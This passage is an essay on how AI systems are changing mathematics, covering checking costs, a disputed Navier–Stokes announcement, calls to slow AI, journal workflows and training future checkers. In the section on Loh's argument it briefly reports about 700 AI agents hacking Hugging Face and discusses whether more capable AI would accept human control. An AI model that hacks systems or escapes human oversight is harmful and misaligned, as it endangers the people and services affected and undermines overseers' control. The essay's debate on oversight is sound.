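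On 26 October, OpenAI released its AI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), as The New York Times reported in *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science* (2026). Lance Fortnow writes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that the refutation came with a machine-checked Lean proof, and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. The Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH) implies ETH, so it is false too. Many results about hard problems assumed ETH or SETH and have now lost that support.

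Saha, Xu and Ye's theorem is still true, because a statement of the form "if A, then B" doesn't become false when A does. A kernel would still accept a correct proof of it. But the theorem is no longer a reason to think finding the furthest pair is hard. A faster method for 3-SAT doesn't by itself provide one for the furthest pair, so whether that problem is hard is an open question again.

Anyone who gave up looking for a faster method because of this theorem was also relying on SETH, which nobody had proved, so even a perfect check of the theorem would not have protected them. The words "under SETH" in the paper's title did give them fair warning, and when the hypothesis was refuted, readers could see at once that this paper was affected. OpenAI's sign error came with no such label. However, that single refutation weakened a great many papers on the same day, whereas the formula assumes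 that errors are independent.

### When reliance is reasonable

Checking everything would be wasteful, so people need a way to decide what to check. A simple rule is to multiply the chance that a result is wrong by the loss if it is, and compare this expected loss with the effort of checking. If the effort is greater, it is reasonable to rely on the result without further checking.

Suppose a mathematician wants to spend next week on an idea that depends on an AI-written lemma, a small theorem used to prove a larger one. She thinks there is a 5% chance that the lemma is wrong, in which case she would waste 40 hours. Her expected loss is 2 hours, and checking the lemma would take 20, so she should use it unchecked. But if the lemma came with Lean code, and she could run the code and read the formal statement in an hour, she should do that first.

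Suppose a railway company plans to install signalling software that is safe only if an AI-proved theorem is correct. The chance of an error is 0.5%, but an error would eventually cause a crash costing $200 million, so the expected loss is $1 million. If specialists can check the theorem for $100,000, the company should pay them. It could reasonably skip the check only if the chance of an error were below 1 in 2,000. People can dispute any price put on a fatal crash, but a higher price would strengthen the case for checking.

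The same theorem could appear in both examples, so whether it is safe to rely on depends on what it is used for. Some losses are also permanent. Acting on faulty AI-made research about AI safety might cause such a loss, in which case even a tiny chance of error could justify a very expensive check.

A check is worth less if it misses errors. If a referee would find only half of them, the railway company should count on the check to prevent only half of its expected loss. The cost of checking also includes any harm from waiting for the answer.

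The chance of error is the hardest number to find, and it varies a lot between AI systems and problems. Tao writes that in the second round of the First Proof challenge, experts refereed solutions by four AI systems to ten research problems. Only seven of the problems had at least one solution that needed no more than minor revisions. Those systems dated from May 2026 and newer ones are better, but an assumed error rate of 0.4% would have been far too low for the proofs the experts refereed.

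People could estimate the error rate by checking a random sample. If specialists read 50 of OpenAI's 722 manuscripts and found no errors, they could be about 95% confident that fewer than 6% of the set were wrong. At 20 hours each, this would take one person half a working year. To lower the limit to 1%, they would need to read about 250 manuscripts without finding an error, which would take two and a half years. A sample can therefore show with fairly little work that a set of papers is good enough for low-stakes use, but the railway company would do better to check the one theorem it needs.

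The rule can also give the wrong answer when many people use the same result. Suppose 30 mathematicians are each in the position of the one with the AI-written lemma. Each expects to lose 2 hours by not checking it and would need 20 hours to check it, so each has good reason to wait for somebody else, and nobody checks. Together they expect to lose 60 hours, three times as long as a single check would take. A journal can solve this problem by asking one referee to check the result for everyone. For most of OpenAI's manuscripts, no journal has done so.

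## The case for slowing AI work in mathematics

A field can shrink its backlog by checking more papers or by receiving fewer. In the earlier example, the field could check 50 papers a month, so its backlog would stop growing if somebody limited new papers to 50 a month.

Who would have to hold back depends on what people want to slow. A company builds a capable model, the company or a customer uses it on an open problem, and somebody announces the result. Delaying the announcement gives the authors time to explain the proof, but the proof already exists. If nobody uses a model on the Hodge conjecture, mathematicians keep that problem for themselves, and people can still use the model to write software. Building more capable models more slowly delays everything those models would have done, including work in medicine.

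### OpenAI's Navier–Stokes announcement

Most of the calls for restraint followed one event in September 2026. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how a fluid such as water moves:

∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u = ν∆u − ∇p + f

Here u is the fluid's velocity, p its pressure, ν its viscosity and f an outside force, such as a spoon stirring it. The million-dollar prize is for settling whether the velocity of a smooth flow can grow without limit in finite time, which mathematicians call blow-up. Under the official rules, the prize can be won with either a proof that blow-up never happens when f is zero or an example in which it does happen. The example may include an outside force as long as the force varies smoothly.

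OpenAI found an example of a fluid that blows up when an external force acts on it. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that 10,000 AI agents running on an unreleased OpenAI model did the work. They took 88 hours, according to Gamburd, and the 166-page proof came with 616,000 lines of Lean. The proof doesn't settle whether a fluid can blow up without an external force.

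About twelve hours before OpenAI's announcement, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University's Courant Institute published related results with Levent Alpöge. The two had worked together privately for about a year, although Alpöge works for Anthropic. Their main theorem was blow-up with a smooth force for the Euler equations, which are the Navier–Stokes equations without viscosity. They believed they had also proved this for a version with weakened viscosity, but Lean had not finished checking that proof. Buckmaster credited the basic idea to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had spent several years constructing blow-ups with rougher forces by hand. He and Alpöge used AI models from Anthropic and OpenAI to take the idea further.

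Buckmaster's public statement also accused OpenAI of misconduct. He says OpenAI staff first told him they had simply given their model the problem statement, but that he learned during the same conversations that a whole team had tried several approaches. He says they eventually agreed that the work had begun only days earlier, after news of his project reached the company. He had been putting his drafts into Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, so he asked whether the model had learned from them. He says they told him it did not look up user data, but did not answer his question about training. He declined their proposals for sharing the announcement and the credit, one of which would have left Alpöge off the paper. He added that he did not know whether OpenAI had used his data.

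Mills (2026) reported in *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* that OpenAI denied any ties to other research, and Howlett (2026) wrote in *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* that the company denied all the allegations. OpenAI's announcement, *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), credits the proof to an internal system and presents the work as part of the company's effort to help scientists. Buckmaster's account is one participant's record of private conversations, and OpenAI's denial comes from the party he accuses, but neither affects whether the theorems are true.

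Part of Buckmaster's story supports slowing down even if OpenAI is right on every disputed point. He and Alpöge had a Lean-checked proof of the Euler result on 22 August, and he wanted to spend weeks making it readable. He published early because he felt outside pressure, and he apologised for the Euler paper, which he called "AI slop". Gamburd notes that Buckmaster explained the main ideas to Tao in a half-hour phone call, so they were not hard to convey, and a few more weeks would probably have produced a much better paper.

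### What the declarations and letters ask for

The Leiden Declaration was published earlier, on 2 June 2026. Its authors drafted it over eight months after a conference in September 2025, according to *Mathematicians warn of AI threats to profession as industry encroaches* (2026). By 19 September it had more than 4,000 signatures. The declaration suggests that the discipline's values may be worth a delay, but it does not propose a fixed waiting period. The regulation its authors want would apply to the companies that build the models, but would not necessarily slow them down.

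An open letter opposing the Caltech Mathathon, a mathematics challenge, appeared two days after OpenAI's announcement and gathered more than 2,000 signatures in just over a week. It had the narrowest target, because cancelling one event would leave every company free to build models, use them on open problems and announce the results. The Fields medallists, whose declaration had over 7,000 signatures by then, complained about the ever faster production of results.

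On 16 September, 42 mathematicians who are Fellows or Foreign Members of the Royal Society, the UK's academy of sciences, wrote to its president, Paul Nurse. Their *Open Letter to Paul Nurse* expressed "extreme concern about the pace of development of AI" and stated that none of them had significant involvement with AI companies. They asked the society to declare an "emergency", according to Times Higher Education's *Royal Society urged to declare AI 'emergency'* (2026). Almost 200 people had signed within a day, and about 500 more mathematicians eventually endorsed the letter.

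The Fellows see AI's rapid progress in mathematics as a warning about other fields. In three months, they watched the leading models go from the level of a strong student to solving several open research questions, and they thought AI might well surpass human mathematicians fairly soon. According to a summary by Коваленко (2026), *МАТЕМАТИКИ ГОВОРЯТЬ ПРО НАДЗВИЧАЙНУ ЗАГРОЗУ ВІД ШІ*, they expect similarly fast progress in cybersecurity, autonomous weapons, and biological and chemical agents, so they think nobody can dismiss warnings about those fields as exaggerated. If the public recognises the danger only when the damage is obvious, it will be too late to respond.

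This concern is about building more capable systems and has little to do with how anyone publishes theorems. Yet Коваленко notes that the Fellows propose neither a plan for regulation nor a moratorium. They want the Royal Society to use its authority to convince the government and the media that there is an emergency, but they leave open how to respond. The society's most visible response so far has been a conference. *Is AI an existential threat to mathematics?* (Luckhurst, 2026) describes about 300 people crowding into its London headquarters on 29 October, with another 700 online.

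Ben Green, one of the conference's conveners, argues in *Open letter from Fellows of the Royal Society on AI existential risk* (Green, 2026) that mathematicians should be the ones to warn about the dangers of AI. The public often suspects that AI companies exaggerate the danger to advertise their products, he writes, but mathematicians can see the speed of progress for themselves. Tao supports the letter but could not sign it because he has worked with AI companies.

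Green is right that the Fellows' testimony is valuable because they don't depend on the companies. But they are experts on how fast AI is improving at mathematics, not biology. Gamburd points out that a proof checker gives a model immediate, free feedback on whether it has succeeded, and that all of mathematics exists as text. A biologist has to grow something and wait. So progress in other fields could be slower than the Fellows fear, although models also get quick feedback in software security, where an attack either works or doesn't.

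Weinreich goes much further than any of these groups by opposing all use of AI in mathematics. Windows on Theory's *Math after AI* (2026) replies that mathematics without AI has no future as an academic field. It points to chess, which is thriving even though computers play it far better than people do, and argues that rejecting AI completely would be unwise even in recreational mathematics. Weinreich could answer that a chess audience pays to watch people play, while universities pay mathematicians largely for results. But this difference also makes his position harder to maintain, because a university that pays for results has little reason to turn down faster ones.

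### Loh's argument that AI must slow down

Po-Shen Loh, a mathematician at Carnegie Mellon University, has the most developed argument for slowing. He starts from what he calls an axiom, that humans should help humanity flourish, and invites every profession to adopt it, including the people who run AI companies. The rest of his argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People must stay in charge of their own future.
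2. Every point at which AI could do serious harm, from banking to drinking water, needs a human expert in control.
3. There are far more of these points than experts.
4. So AI companies must slow to the pace of the people who can oversee their systems, or disasters will force them to.

Loh bases the first premise on the observation that no intelligent species has ever handed control of its future to a much less capable one, so he doesn't expect far more capable AI systems to take orders from people. He quotes the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who could think of only one good example of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one: a baby and its mother.

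The observation is weaker than it sounds, because no species has ever built and trained a more capable one, so no past case is quite like AI. It is still a reason to be careful about a handover that people might never reverse. The axiom doesn't settle the matter either, because someone could want humanity to flourish and think it would flourish best if AI systems made the big decisions. Sahai considers this a serious position. To answer it, Loh has to show that people can't yet trust AI systems to decide in humanity's interest. He mentions that roughly 700 AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, which is decent evidence about the systems of 2026.

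The second premise rests on a difference between old and new software. Programmers wrote the instructions that older software followed, but nobody can predict what a frontier model will do by reading its artificial neurons. Banks and waterworks therefore need some protection against their AI systems, but that protection doesn't always have to be an expert in banking or water. When mathematicians checked the Riemann proof, kernels checked 17 million lines and people had to judge only a few statements and definitions. An expert's control may also be only nominal, as it was for the officers who approved military targets in twenty seconds. Loh could more defensibly claim that every such point needs a check that works, and that for many of them nobody has yet found one that works without experts.

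Whether there are too few experts depends on how many systems each can oversee. Suppose 10,000 experts oversee five systems each, or 50,000 in total. If the number of systems doubles every year while the number of experts grows by 5%, then after three years there will be 400,000 systems and about 11,600 experts, or nearly 35 systems per expert. To keep it at five, companies would have to add systems no faster than 5% a year. If the number of systems kept doubling, better tools would have to let each expert oversee about 90% more systems every year. Loh's premise is true if the tools improve more slowly than that.

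The shortage could also be worse than Loh suggests. If no human can follow a system's work, hiring more experts won't help, and slowing down will help only if people could eventually learn to follow it. Campante (2026) is more hopeful. He argues in *AI being great at math makes human mathematicians more valuable, not less* that knowledge is useless unless somebody understands it well enough to apply it, so experts who can work out what an AI system has done may become more valuable even as AI erodes their skills.

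Loh goes further and predicts a "tsunami" of jobs, but a need for overseers doesn't guarantee that anyone will pay for them. A company will hire an overseer if a law requires it or if it expects to bear the losses from an accident. If those losses would fall on strangers, it may not hire one.

Loh expects unstaffed control points to fail, and the failures to slow the companies down if they don't slow down voluntarily. But failures could be frequent and bearable, as they are with computer fraud, and companies could keep going. After a bad accident, a company might replace its human overseers with another AI system because it is faster. A disaster might also be too severe for slowing down afterwards to help. Experience in mathematics does not support the idea that failures force restraint. When OpenAI found the sign error in its October manuscripts, it withdrew three of them and carried on,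 which was reasonable because hardly anyone had been harmed.

Loh's argument, then, has gaps as a forecast. It works better as a rule for setting the pace: people should not put AI systems in charge of dangerous things faster than they can provide checks that work. That rule restricts where companies use their systems. It has little bearing on publishing theorems, since a proof on a server does not control anything dangerous, such as a water supply.

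### Do mathematicians just want to keep control?

Some economists have little sympathy for the mathematicians. Loh sums up the critics' view as a call for mathematicians to adapt and cede control. He reports that Tyler Cowen rejected the most cynical readings of the mathematicians' motives but still strongly disagreed with them. Joshua Gans concluded that "this is a loss of control from incumbents in a scientific field".

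Gans (2026), in *The Mathematicians are struggling*, points out that mathematicians themselves chose the Millennium Problems, offered a million dollars for each and never excluded computers. He is not surprised that an industry obsessed with benchmarks went after this one, and he adds that nobody complained until an AI system succeeded. When Grigori Perelman solved one of the seven problems in 2002, mathematicians offered him a Fields Medal and published no letter of regret. Gans also writes that if the real benefit came from the search for a solution, mathematicians have had decades to enjoy it and can still try to solve the problem for themselves.

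Gans reasonably argues that people who offer a prize for a solution should not be surprised when someone supplies one. But the Clay Institute also requires that other mathematicians accept the solution. Its first reaction to OpenAI's proof was that the problem had "apparently been settled".

The Leiden authors warned about the industry's influence three months before the Navier–Stokes announcement, so he is wrong that nobody complained beforehand. The search was also still producing ideas, since Buckmaster and Alpöge built on work that Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had done in the previous few years. The comparison with Perelman is more interesting. Perelman's papers were hard, but he understood them, and other mathematicians spent years working through them. Gamburd notes that nobody had publicly claimed to have read all of OpenAI's proof when it appeared. That proof was also followed a month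 later by 722 more manuscripts, whereas Perelman followed his four years' work with nothing on that scale.

Incumbents can have selfish motives and still be right. Doctors who object to unlicensed surgeons protect their patients as well as their own incomes. To tell whether mathematicians are protecting only themselves, one can ask what outsiders would lose if mathematicians lost control. Outsiders would lose little if a famous problem stopped being a human contest, but more if nobody were left who could tell a hospital or a railway company what a theorem does and doesn't guarantee. The Fellows of the Royal Society have a stronger case than colleagues who mainly defend their own research, because the dangers they describe would affect everyone. Loh praised their letter for this reason.

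Mathematicians may also have less to lose than Gans supposes. Braverman (2026), in *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, thinks they have made themselves spectators by asking what will happen to mathematics, and wants them to decide what they want to happen. No company can make them find a theorem interesting or teach it to their students. Guillen (2026), in *Happy, those able to know the causes of things*, thinks new mathematical ideas from an AI model should be a source of communal pride, because the model draws on the work of generations of mathematicians. He separates the technology from the companies that sell it, and hopes communities will develop their own models. If he is right, mathematicians should object to how OpenAI behaves but have no reason to want less capable models.

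### What a delay costs

Suppose that 100 researchers each spend five hours a week on a problem that a company has secretly solved. If the company takes eight weeks to write a readable paper, the researchers waste 4,000 hours. But if the better paper saves each of 200 readers 30 hours, it saves 6,000 hours in total, and the delay was worthwhile. With only 100 readers, it would save 3,000 hours, and the company should have published at once. Even a week's delay would be harmful if the result could shorten hospital waiting lists, because patients would wait longer for care.

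A company could prevent most of this wasted effort by announcing that it has a proof and publishing the paper later. But an announcement also helps rivals, because they learn that the problem can be solved. On 3 September, Buckmaster worried about a rumour that Anthropic had resolved a major problem. He suspected the rumour was a garbled account of his own work.

These calculations apply only to announcements. If companies built more capable models more slowly, nobody could list the delayed results, and the largest losses might be outside mathematics. The benefits would also be harder to count than the hours saved by a readable paper, because the Fellows want to avoid a catastrophe whose probability is disputed.

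### If the other laboratory doesn't wait

Even a laboratory that wants to wait may think waiting is pointless, because a rival will publish the same result. Suppose laboratories A and B each have an AI-written proof of the same famous theorem. Each can announce it now or spend two months writing a readable paper. The first laboratory to announce gets 6 points of credit for the theorem, and if they announce together, each gets 3. A readable paper is worth another 2 points to the laboratory that writes it.

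| | B waits | B announces now |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | A gets 5, B gets 5 | A gets 2, B gets 6 |
| A announces now | A gets 6, B gets 2 | A gets 3, B gets 3 |

If laboratory B waits, laboratory A gets 6 points by announcing now and 5 by waiting. If B announces now, A gets 3 by also announcing now and 2 by waiting. A therefore does better by announcing now whatever B does, and the same is true of B. So both announce now and get 3 points each, although they would have got 5 each if both had waited. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Each laboratory can truthfully say that waiting would only have given the other the credit.

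The September announcements resemble the bottom right-hand corner because two results came out within twelve hours of each other and at least one author apologised for his paper. The resemblance isn't exact, since the two theorems were different and OpenAI had its own reasons for publishing.

Several changes would make waiting the better choice:

- Journals, prize committees and employers could value explanation more. If a readable paper were worth 4 points instead of 2, each laboratory would get 7 by waiting alongside its rival and 4 by waiting alone, against 6 and 3 for announcing now.
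- They could also give less credit for being first. If the theorem were worth 3 points instead of 6, waiting would again be better whatever the rival did.
- A penalty of more than 1 point for publishing an unreadable proof would have the same effect. Mathematicians could impose it by refusing to referee such papers.
- A trusted body could hold dated, sealed copies of proofs, so that a laboratory would keep its share of the credit while it finished the paper. Newton did something similar when he sent Leibniz his method of fluxions as an anagram. Gamburd tells that story as an example of the secrecy that journals later replaced, so a deposit would need a time limit.

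The laboratories could also solve the problem themselves if they expect to race again. Suppose each waits before announcing, but never waits again once the other has announced at once. A laboratory that announces at once gains 1 point in that race and loses 2 in every later one, so it gains nothing overall if there is always at least a one-in-three chance of another race. But this works only if each laboratory can tell what the other is doing, and a third laboratory that always announces at once would ruin the arrangement.

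The table shows only what the laboratories gain. If A waits and B doesn't, A loses the credit, but its restraint is still useful to mathematicians, who get B's result immediately and A's readable paper two months later.

Changing the incentives to build more capable models would be harder. The company that builds the best model first wins customers outside mathematics, and journals can't offer a comparable reward for waiting.

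## Changing how mathematicians work

In *Mathematics of the Future*, Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) doubt that mathematicians can stop AI or even slow it down much. Even if AI progress ended today, they write, mathematicians would still have to change how they teach, do research and communicate. Others have proposed changes to almost every part of the profession, from checking proofs to choosing colleagues. Some of these changes would save much more time than others.

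### Why faster proofs save less time than expected

In *Scattered thoughts on how doing math feels these days*, the blogger dynomight (2026) reports being about 50% more productive at mathematics with AI, even though AI can often do in a few minutes what used to take hours. Besides proving things, dynomight has to think of theorems, write them down and reorganise everything until it is clear, and AI is still bad at some of this. Similarly, planes that flew ten times as fast wouldn't make the trip from a London flat to a Rome flat ten times shorter, because passengers would still have to get to the airport and wait to board.

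Suppose AI speeds up steps that used to take a share *p* of the total time, and makes them *s* times as fast. Those steps now take *p*/*s*, while the rest still takes 1 − *p*. The whole job gets faster by a factor of

1/((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. Suppose a project used to take 100 hours, and AI now does 35 hours of that work 20 times as fast. Those 35 hours shrink to 1.75, so the whole project takes 66.75 hours and is about 1.5 times as fast as before. These shares are invented, but they show how a 20-fold speed-up in some steps can produce dynomight's 50% overall. If AI did its part instantly, the project would be only 1.54 times as fast. Keeping the 20-fold speed-up and halving the other 65 hours would make it 2.9 times as fast.

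Pixton, a mathematician at the University of Michigan, describes a case where *p* is small (2026). An AI agent now writes the code for his examples in a fraction of the time, but he says little feels different beyond the bit of time saved.

Both accounts are personal impressions. In Epoch AI's *AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time*, Daniel Litt complains that many people talk about accelerating science without trying to test it rigorously. He asks whether research is faster if a model can find lemma 3.7 in a paper but can't supply a good idea.

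The formula also assumes that people keep their old routine and finish parts of it sooner. dynomight doubts that this will last. If batteries cost 1% of what they do now, people would probably rebuild the whole energy system around them, and proofs that are easy to produce might change mathematics as much. But if doing mathematics includes understanding it, how fast people can understand it still limits how fast it can advance. dynomight thinks mathematics could go a lot faster before reaching that limit.

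### Machine-checked proofs and AI critics

Journals could require authors to submit Lean code with AI-written proofs. Referees would no longer have to look for broken steps, and AI systems would do most of the extra work. A specialist would still have to check that the formal statement matches the theorem in the paper, because a journal that required only that the code compile would accept the October manuscripts whose code doesn't state the main theorem.

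The rule would also be harder on authors in subjects that Lean's main library doesn't cover. They would have to write the definitions first, and somebody would have to check those too. A journal could exempt proofs written by humans, but it would then depend on authors to say how they had used AI. Guo (2026), in *Evaluating mathematical merit*, suggests disclosing AI use by function, such as searching the literature, looking for counterexamples or repairing a proof.

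Mathematicians can also ask AI models to criticise a proof before anyone reads it. Idrissi (2026), in *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, gives a promising argument to two or three other models, asks them to find its flaws, and then reads it critically himself. The models' objections often save him time. He doesn't treat their agreement as confirmation, because different models' errors are not independent.

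Suppose each of three models misses 20 of every 100 flaws. If their misses were unrelated, all three would miss the same flaw less than 1% of the time (0.2³ = 0.008). But suppose 15 of those 20 are flaws that every model misses, perhaps because the models learned from the same papers. Then all three miss at least 15 flaws in 100, and adding ten more such models would not catch those 15. Someone who assumed the misses were independent would underestimate the risk by a factor of almost 20.

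Nobody has established the actual error rates. Idrissi's evidence is his own experience that a model can surround one mistake, such as an extra hypothesis or a misapplied theorem, with a great deal of sensible mathematics. In the comparison of Euclid proofs, different models built proofs in similar ways, which makes shared blind spots more plausible but doesn't measure them. Researchers could measure them by planting known errors in proofs and counting how often all the models miss the same one.

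Even critics with the same blind spots can be useful for rejecting proofs. If a model points to a division by zero on page 12, a person can check that page. When every model approves, the person has learned much less and still has to read the proof. Idrissi also wants independent audits to continue after a system has earned trust, because the system may perform differently after an update or on a new subject.

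### Credit for explaining

Lean and AI critics help people check whether a proof is correct, but people still have to understand it. Sanderson, who makes videos about mathematics, wants universities to give academic credit for "motivated explanations", which answer the question "how would you think of that?"

The usual proof that there are infinitely many primes shows what he means. If you multiply together the primes in any finite list and add 1, no prime on the list divides the result, so it must have a prime factor that isn't on the list. The proof is short and correct, but it doesn't show how anyone would think of multiplying the primes and adding 1.

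A motivated explanation would begin with the need for a number that no prime on the list divides. One might first try a very large number, but large numbers can have small factors. The product of the whole list seems even less suitable, since every prime on the list divides it. But the number just after a multiple of 7 is never a multiple of 7, and the same is true for every other prime. Adding 1 to the product therefore gives a number that no prime on the list divides.

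In Sanderson's account, a proof can start with a new construction, while a motivated explanation may introduce one only after establishing the problem it solves. The explanation may also begin with a natural idea that turns out to be wrong, and it should make clear why the theorem was worth stating.

The people who understand a result would do this work, but they now have little reason to. Bessis once announced what he considers his best theorem in a remark on the last slide of a talk, hoping that somebody would write it up. He now thinks that claiming the result removed anyone else's incentive to write it up. Timothy Gowers spent about half his working time for five years editing *The Princeton Companion to Mathematics*, a guide to the whole subject. He told an interviewer that a Fields Medal makes people feel freer to take on such work.

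Sanderson admits that no software will ever check motivated explanations the way Lean checks proofs. Committees would have to judge them, and might reward a pleasant story that leaves out the hard part. AI systems may also learn to write them well, and then an explanation would no longer show that its author understood the mathematics. Readers would still have good explanations, but committees could no longer rely on them to choose people.

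Volunteers are already rewriting OpenAI's October manuscripts. In *oai-math-revised*, Nellore, Schmitt and colleagues (2026) invite students, professors and enthusiasts to improve the write-ups and their citations, and ask for reviewers in each subject. The project addresses the right bottleneck, but volunteers may be the wrong people to do the work. Huiberts points out that journals usually send a badly written paper back to its author. Here unpaid mathematicians are revising a company's manuscripts, and they may tire of it without something like Sanderson's credit.

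### Problems that need more than an answer

Terence Tao has proposed that people who pose open problems mark some of them as needing an analysis as well as an answer. Anyone who solved a marked problem would have to show what can be learned from the solution. Tao wants to protect good problems, which he thinks are becoming scarce. Tao (2026) compares them to drinking water, which can run short even in a country surrounded by ocean. Anyone can ask for a very distant digit of π, but people would probably learn nothing from finding it.

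Tao observes that even a rumour that somebody is working on a problem can now set off a massive AI effort to solve it, before the original project has reached its potential. He fears that mathematicians will start keeping promising directions secret.

A company can still publish a bare answer, but a label denies it full credit, which works as long as the company cares what mathematicians think. Tao has also suggested that AI companies compete to be first to announce a mathematical insight instead of a solution. A company could easily call any result an insight, so somebody would have to judge the entries.

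Colbrook (2026), in *AIM*, has started something close to this in applied mathematics, a public list of open problems with precise statements, motivation and references. The list gives a solver more to respond to than a yes-or-no question. Freedman (2026), in *Mathematicians*, goes much further towards openness and imagines a shared workspace where mathematicians give their ideas to AI models, which pass them on to anyone who could use them and record how useful each one was. Departments could turn that record into a score for hiring. Mathematicians would have to accept losing races to one another, and a score that affects their careers would soon tempt them to write ideas that score well.

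András Juhász, in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026), warns against preserving unsolved problems just to protect a familiar way of working. His warning is an objection to keeping a useful answer from the public so that mathematicians can enjoy the search, but not to Tao's labels, which let anyone solve the problem.

### Whom to hire and which mathematics to value

Explaining mathematics won't become a career until hiring committees reward it. Baker notes that committees have judged papers by the prestige of the journal and people by their papers, and that both measures are rapidly becoming unreliable. Etingof and Gerovitch want committees to rely more on talks, discussion and oral examination. Someone who presents an AI-written proof as their own will struggle to answer questions about it, such as what happens if one of the hypotheses is removed.

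Oral examinations would take up a lot of senior mathematicians' time. If three examiners together spent an hour with each of 300 applicants, they would spend a combined 900 hours. A department would therefore examine only a shortlist, and might go back to counting papers to choose it. Oral examinations also favour people who think quickly and speak confidently, and many good mathematicians do neither.

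Guo proposes to keep judging papers but to give no credit for anything that standard AI tools can reproduce, even if a human did it by hand. Authors would get credit for choosing the problem, making the decisive observation or creating a concept. This would stop people from building careers on repeated prompting. But the value of a paper would fall whenever the models improved, and a student who spent three months proving a lemma to learn the technique would get no credit for it.

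Calegari wants to hire people who return to subjects that seem finished, rewrite the work and look for the paths it missed, as Gorenstein, Lyons and Solomon did for the classification of finite simple groups. Many mathematicians lost interest in the subject after the classification was announced, although rich questions remained, such as why the largest of the exceptional groups exists. Calegari thinks the October papers could have the same effect on other fields. A single department can start hiring this way now, but the people it hires may find it hard to get grants if funding agencies keep counting theorems.

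The same standards may not suit every kind of mathematics. Antieau (2026), in *Fast math/slow math*, compares fast and slow mathematics to fast food and the slow food movement. He loves reading a single paper over several months, but engineers and scientists need mathematics too. He thinks mathematicians will lose their place in society if they refuse tools that could help with its hardest problems. With separate standards, an engineer could ask for a correct result and a clear statement of when it applies, while a slow mathematics journal could expect its authors to understand everything they publish.

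Two standards would relieve slow mathematicians of the pressure to produce if people applied both honestly, but an author could let a model do the work and submit the paper as slow mathematics. In *Slow Maths*, Gallagher (2026), who heads the French Mathematical Society, calls AI use "doping" and adds that institutions sometimes provide unlimited access to it. A theorem carries no trace of how its author found it, so the closest equivalent to an athlete's blood test is probably an oral examination.

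Braverman thinks mathematicians must also decide which mathematics matters. While hard theorems were scarce, people could treat difficulty as a sign of importance, but now machines can overcome technical barriers on demand. Outsiders may accuse mathematicians of changing their standards once machines meet them. He replies that revising those standards is their job, and that nobody would blame appraisers for lowering the price of gold if someone found a way to make it.

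Good judgment about what is valuable would keep mathematicians from spending their limited attention on whatever the models happen to produce. But a profession that decides for itself what is valuable can always decide in its own favour, and taxpayers don't have to agree. Braverman answers complaints about the cost by noting that the United States has only about 8,000 academic research mathematicians. That makes the subject cheap to support, but it doesn't show that mathematicians judge well.

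### From AI output to accepted result

OpenAI's manuscript on Lech's multiplicity conjecture came with Lean code that proves only one of its corollaries. A journal that adopted several of these changes might handle it like this:

| Step | Who does most of the work | What a person has to do |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Submit the paper and code | AI system | Disclose how the authors used AI |
| 2. Compare the code with the conjecture | An algebraist who reads Lean | Notice that the code proves only the corollary, and send it back |
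| 3. Formalise the rest and run the kernels | AI system and kernels | Read the new formal statement and its definitions |
| 4. Look for gaps and missing credit in the written proof | Two or three other models | Decide which objections are real |
| 5. Write a motivated explanation | A mathematician, with AI help | Find the main idea and say which steps are new |
| 6. Present it at a seminar | The same mathematician | Answer questions without AI |
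| 7. Accept the paper | Referee and editor | Judge its importance and take responsibility |

If the AI system can't complete the third step, the written proof may have a gap, or the system may not be good enough at writing Lean. The journal can publish the corollary in the meantime.

AI systems could do most of steps 3 and 4 overnight. The algebraist's comparison might take an afternoon and the explanation might take weeks, so the explanation now determines how long the work takes. A model that helped the mathematician find the main idea could speed this up a lot, whereas more AI critics would hardly help. In *AIM 2027 Vision for the Netherlands*, Brune and van Erven (2026) would keep people responsible for understanding a result, judging its value and standing behind its correctness, whatever AI does. That rule fits the last three steps, although an editor who takes responsibility for correctness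 will in practice be trusting the kernels and the algebraist.

Etingof and Gerovitch propose AI research labs that combine collective human thinking with careful use and checking of AI output. A lab could divide the table's human steps among its members, so that the student who reads the definitions can ask the person who knows the subject. But if the lab's funding depended on how many papers it produced, its students might spend years on step 2 and never reach step 5.

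### Where the next checkers will come from

The changed workflow needs people with good judgement at several points. In Proofs and Prompts' *Who will become the new mathematicians of Math 2.0?* (2026), an anonymous doctoral student asks how people who have never failed at a proof will learn to recognise a promising strategy. Established mathematicians learned this by spending years failing to prove things. Many now look forward to handing that work to AI, which they can do because they already have the judgement.

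Osano (2026), in *Ascertaining Learning*, expands on the objection, drawing on research suggesting that people form mathematical concepts by working with them, and that the conditions that make learning feel easiest often produce the least lasting skill. For instance, students who can recite the definition of a limit often can't use it. If AI does the routine work before a student has learned to do it, the student may never develop the judgement that was supposed to replace that work.

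People made similar predictions about calculators, and on balance the feared collapse didn't happen. Osano replies that calculators were safe because students learned the basics first and still had to learn to construct proofs and explain results, which a calculator can't do. AI produces plausible work at every level and can be confidently wrong in ways a beginner won't notice.

However, checking an answer doesn't always take the skill needed to produce it. A student who can't find the integral of *xeˣ* can still check an AI system's answer, (*x* − 1)*eˣ*, by differentiating it, which gives *eˣ* + (*x* − 1)*eˣ* = *xeˣ*. A model of an epidemic can't be checked so easily, because the student has to judge whether its assumptions are reasonable. Osano accepts that some checks are easy and others take nearly as much skill as doing the work. He therefore proposes that students follow the rule "construct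 before you delegate" and delegate only as much as they can check themselves.

Proof-assistant kernels now do much of the checking that used to need an expert, but most of the remaining checking, such as judging whether the definitions are right, still takes a lot of expert time.

The evidence that mathematicians are losing skills is still limited. Most of the research Osano cites predates generative AI, and he leaves open whether students must do the work before they can judge it or whether teachers have simply always taught it in that order. Ranade (2026), in *AI, Mathematics, Education, and a public goods problem*, quotes a student who used to be very motivated but no longer feels like making any effort, now that models can do everything from a prompt. Freedman reports the opposite, that AI has made mathematicians study harder than they have since school. But he is describing people who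 learned mathematics without AI, so his experience shows little about beginners.

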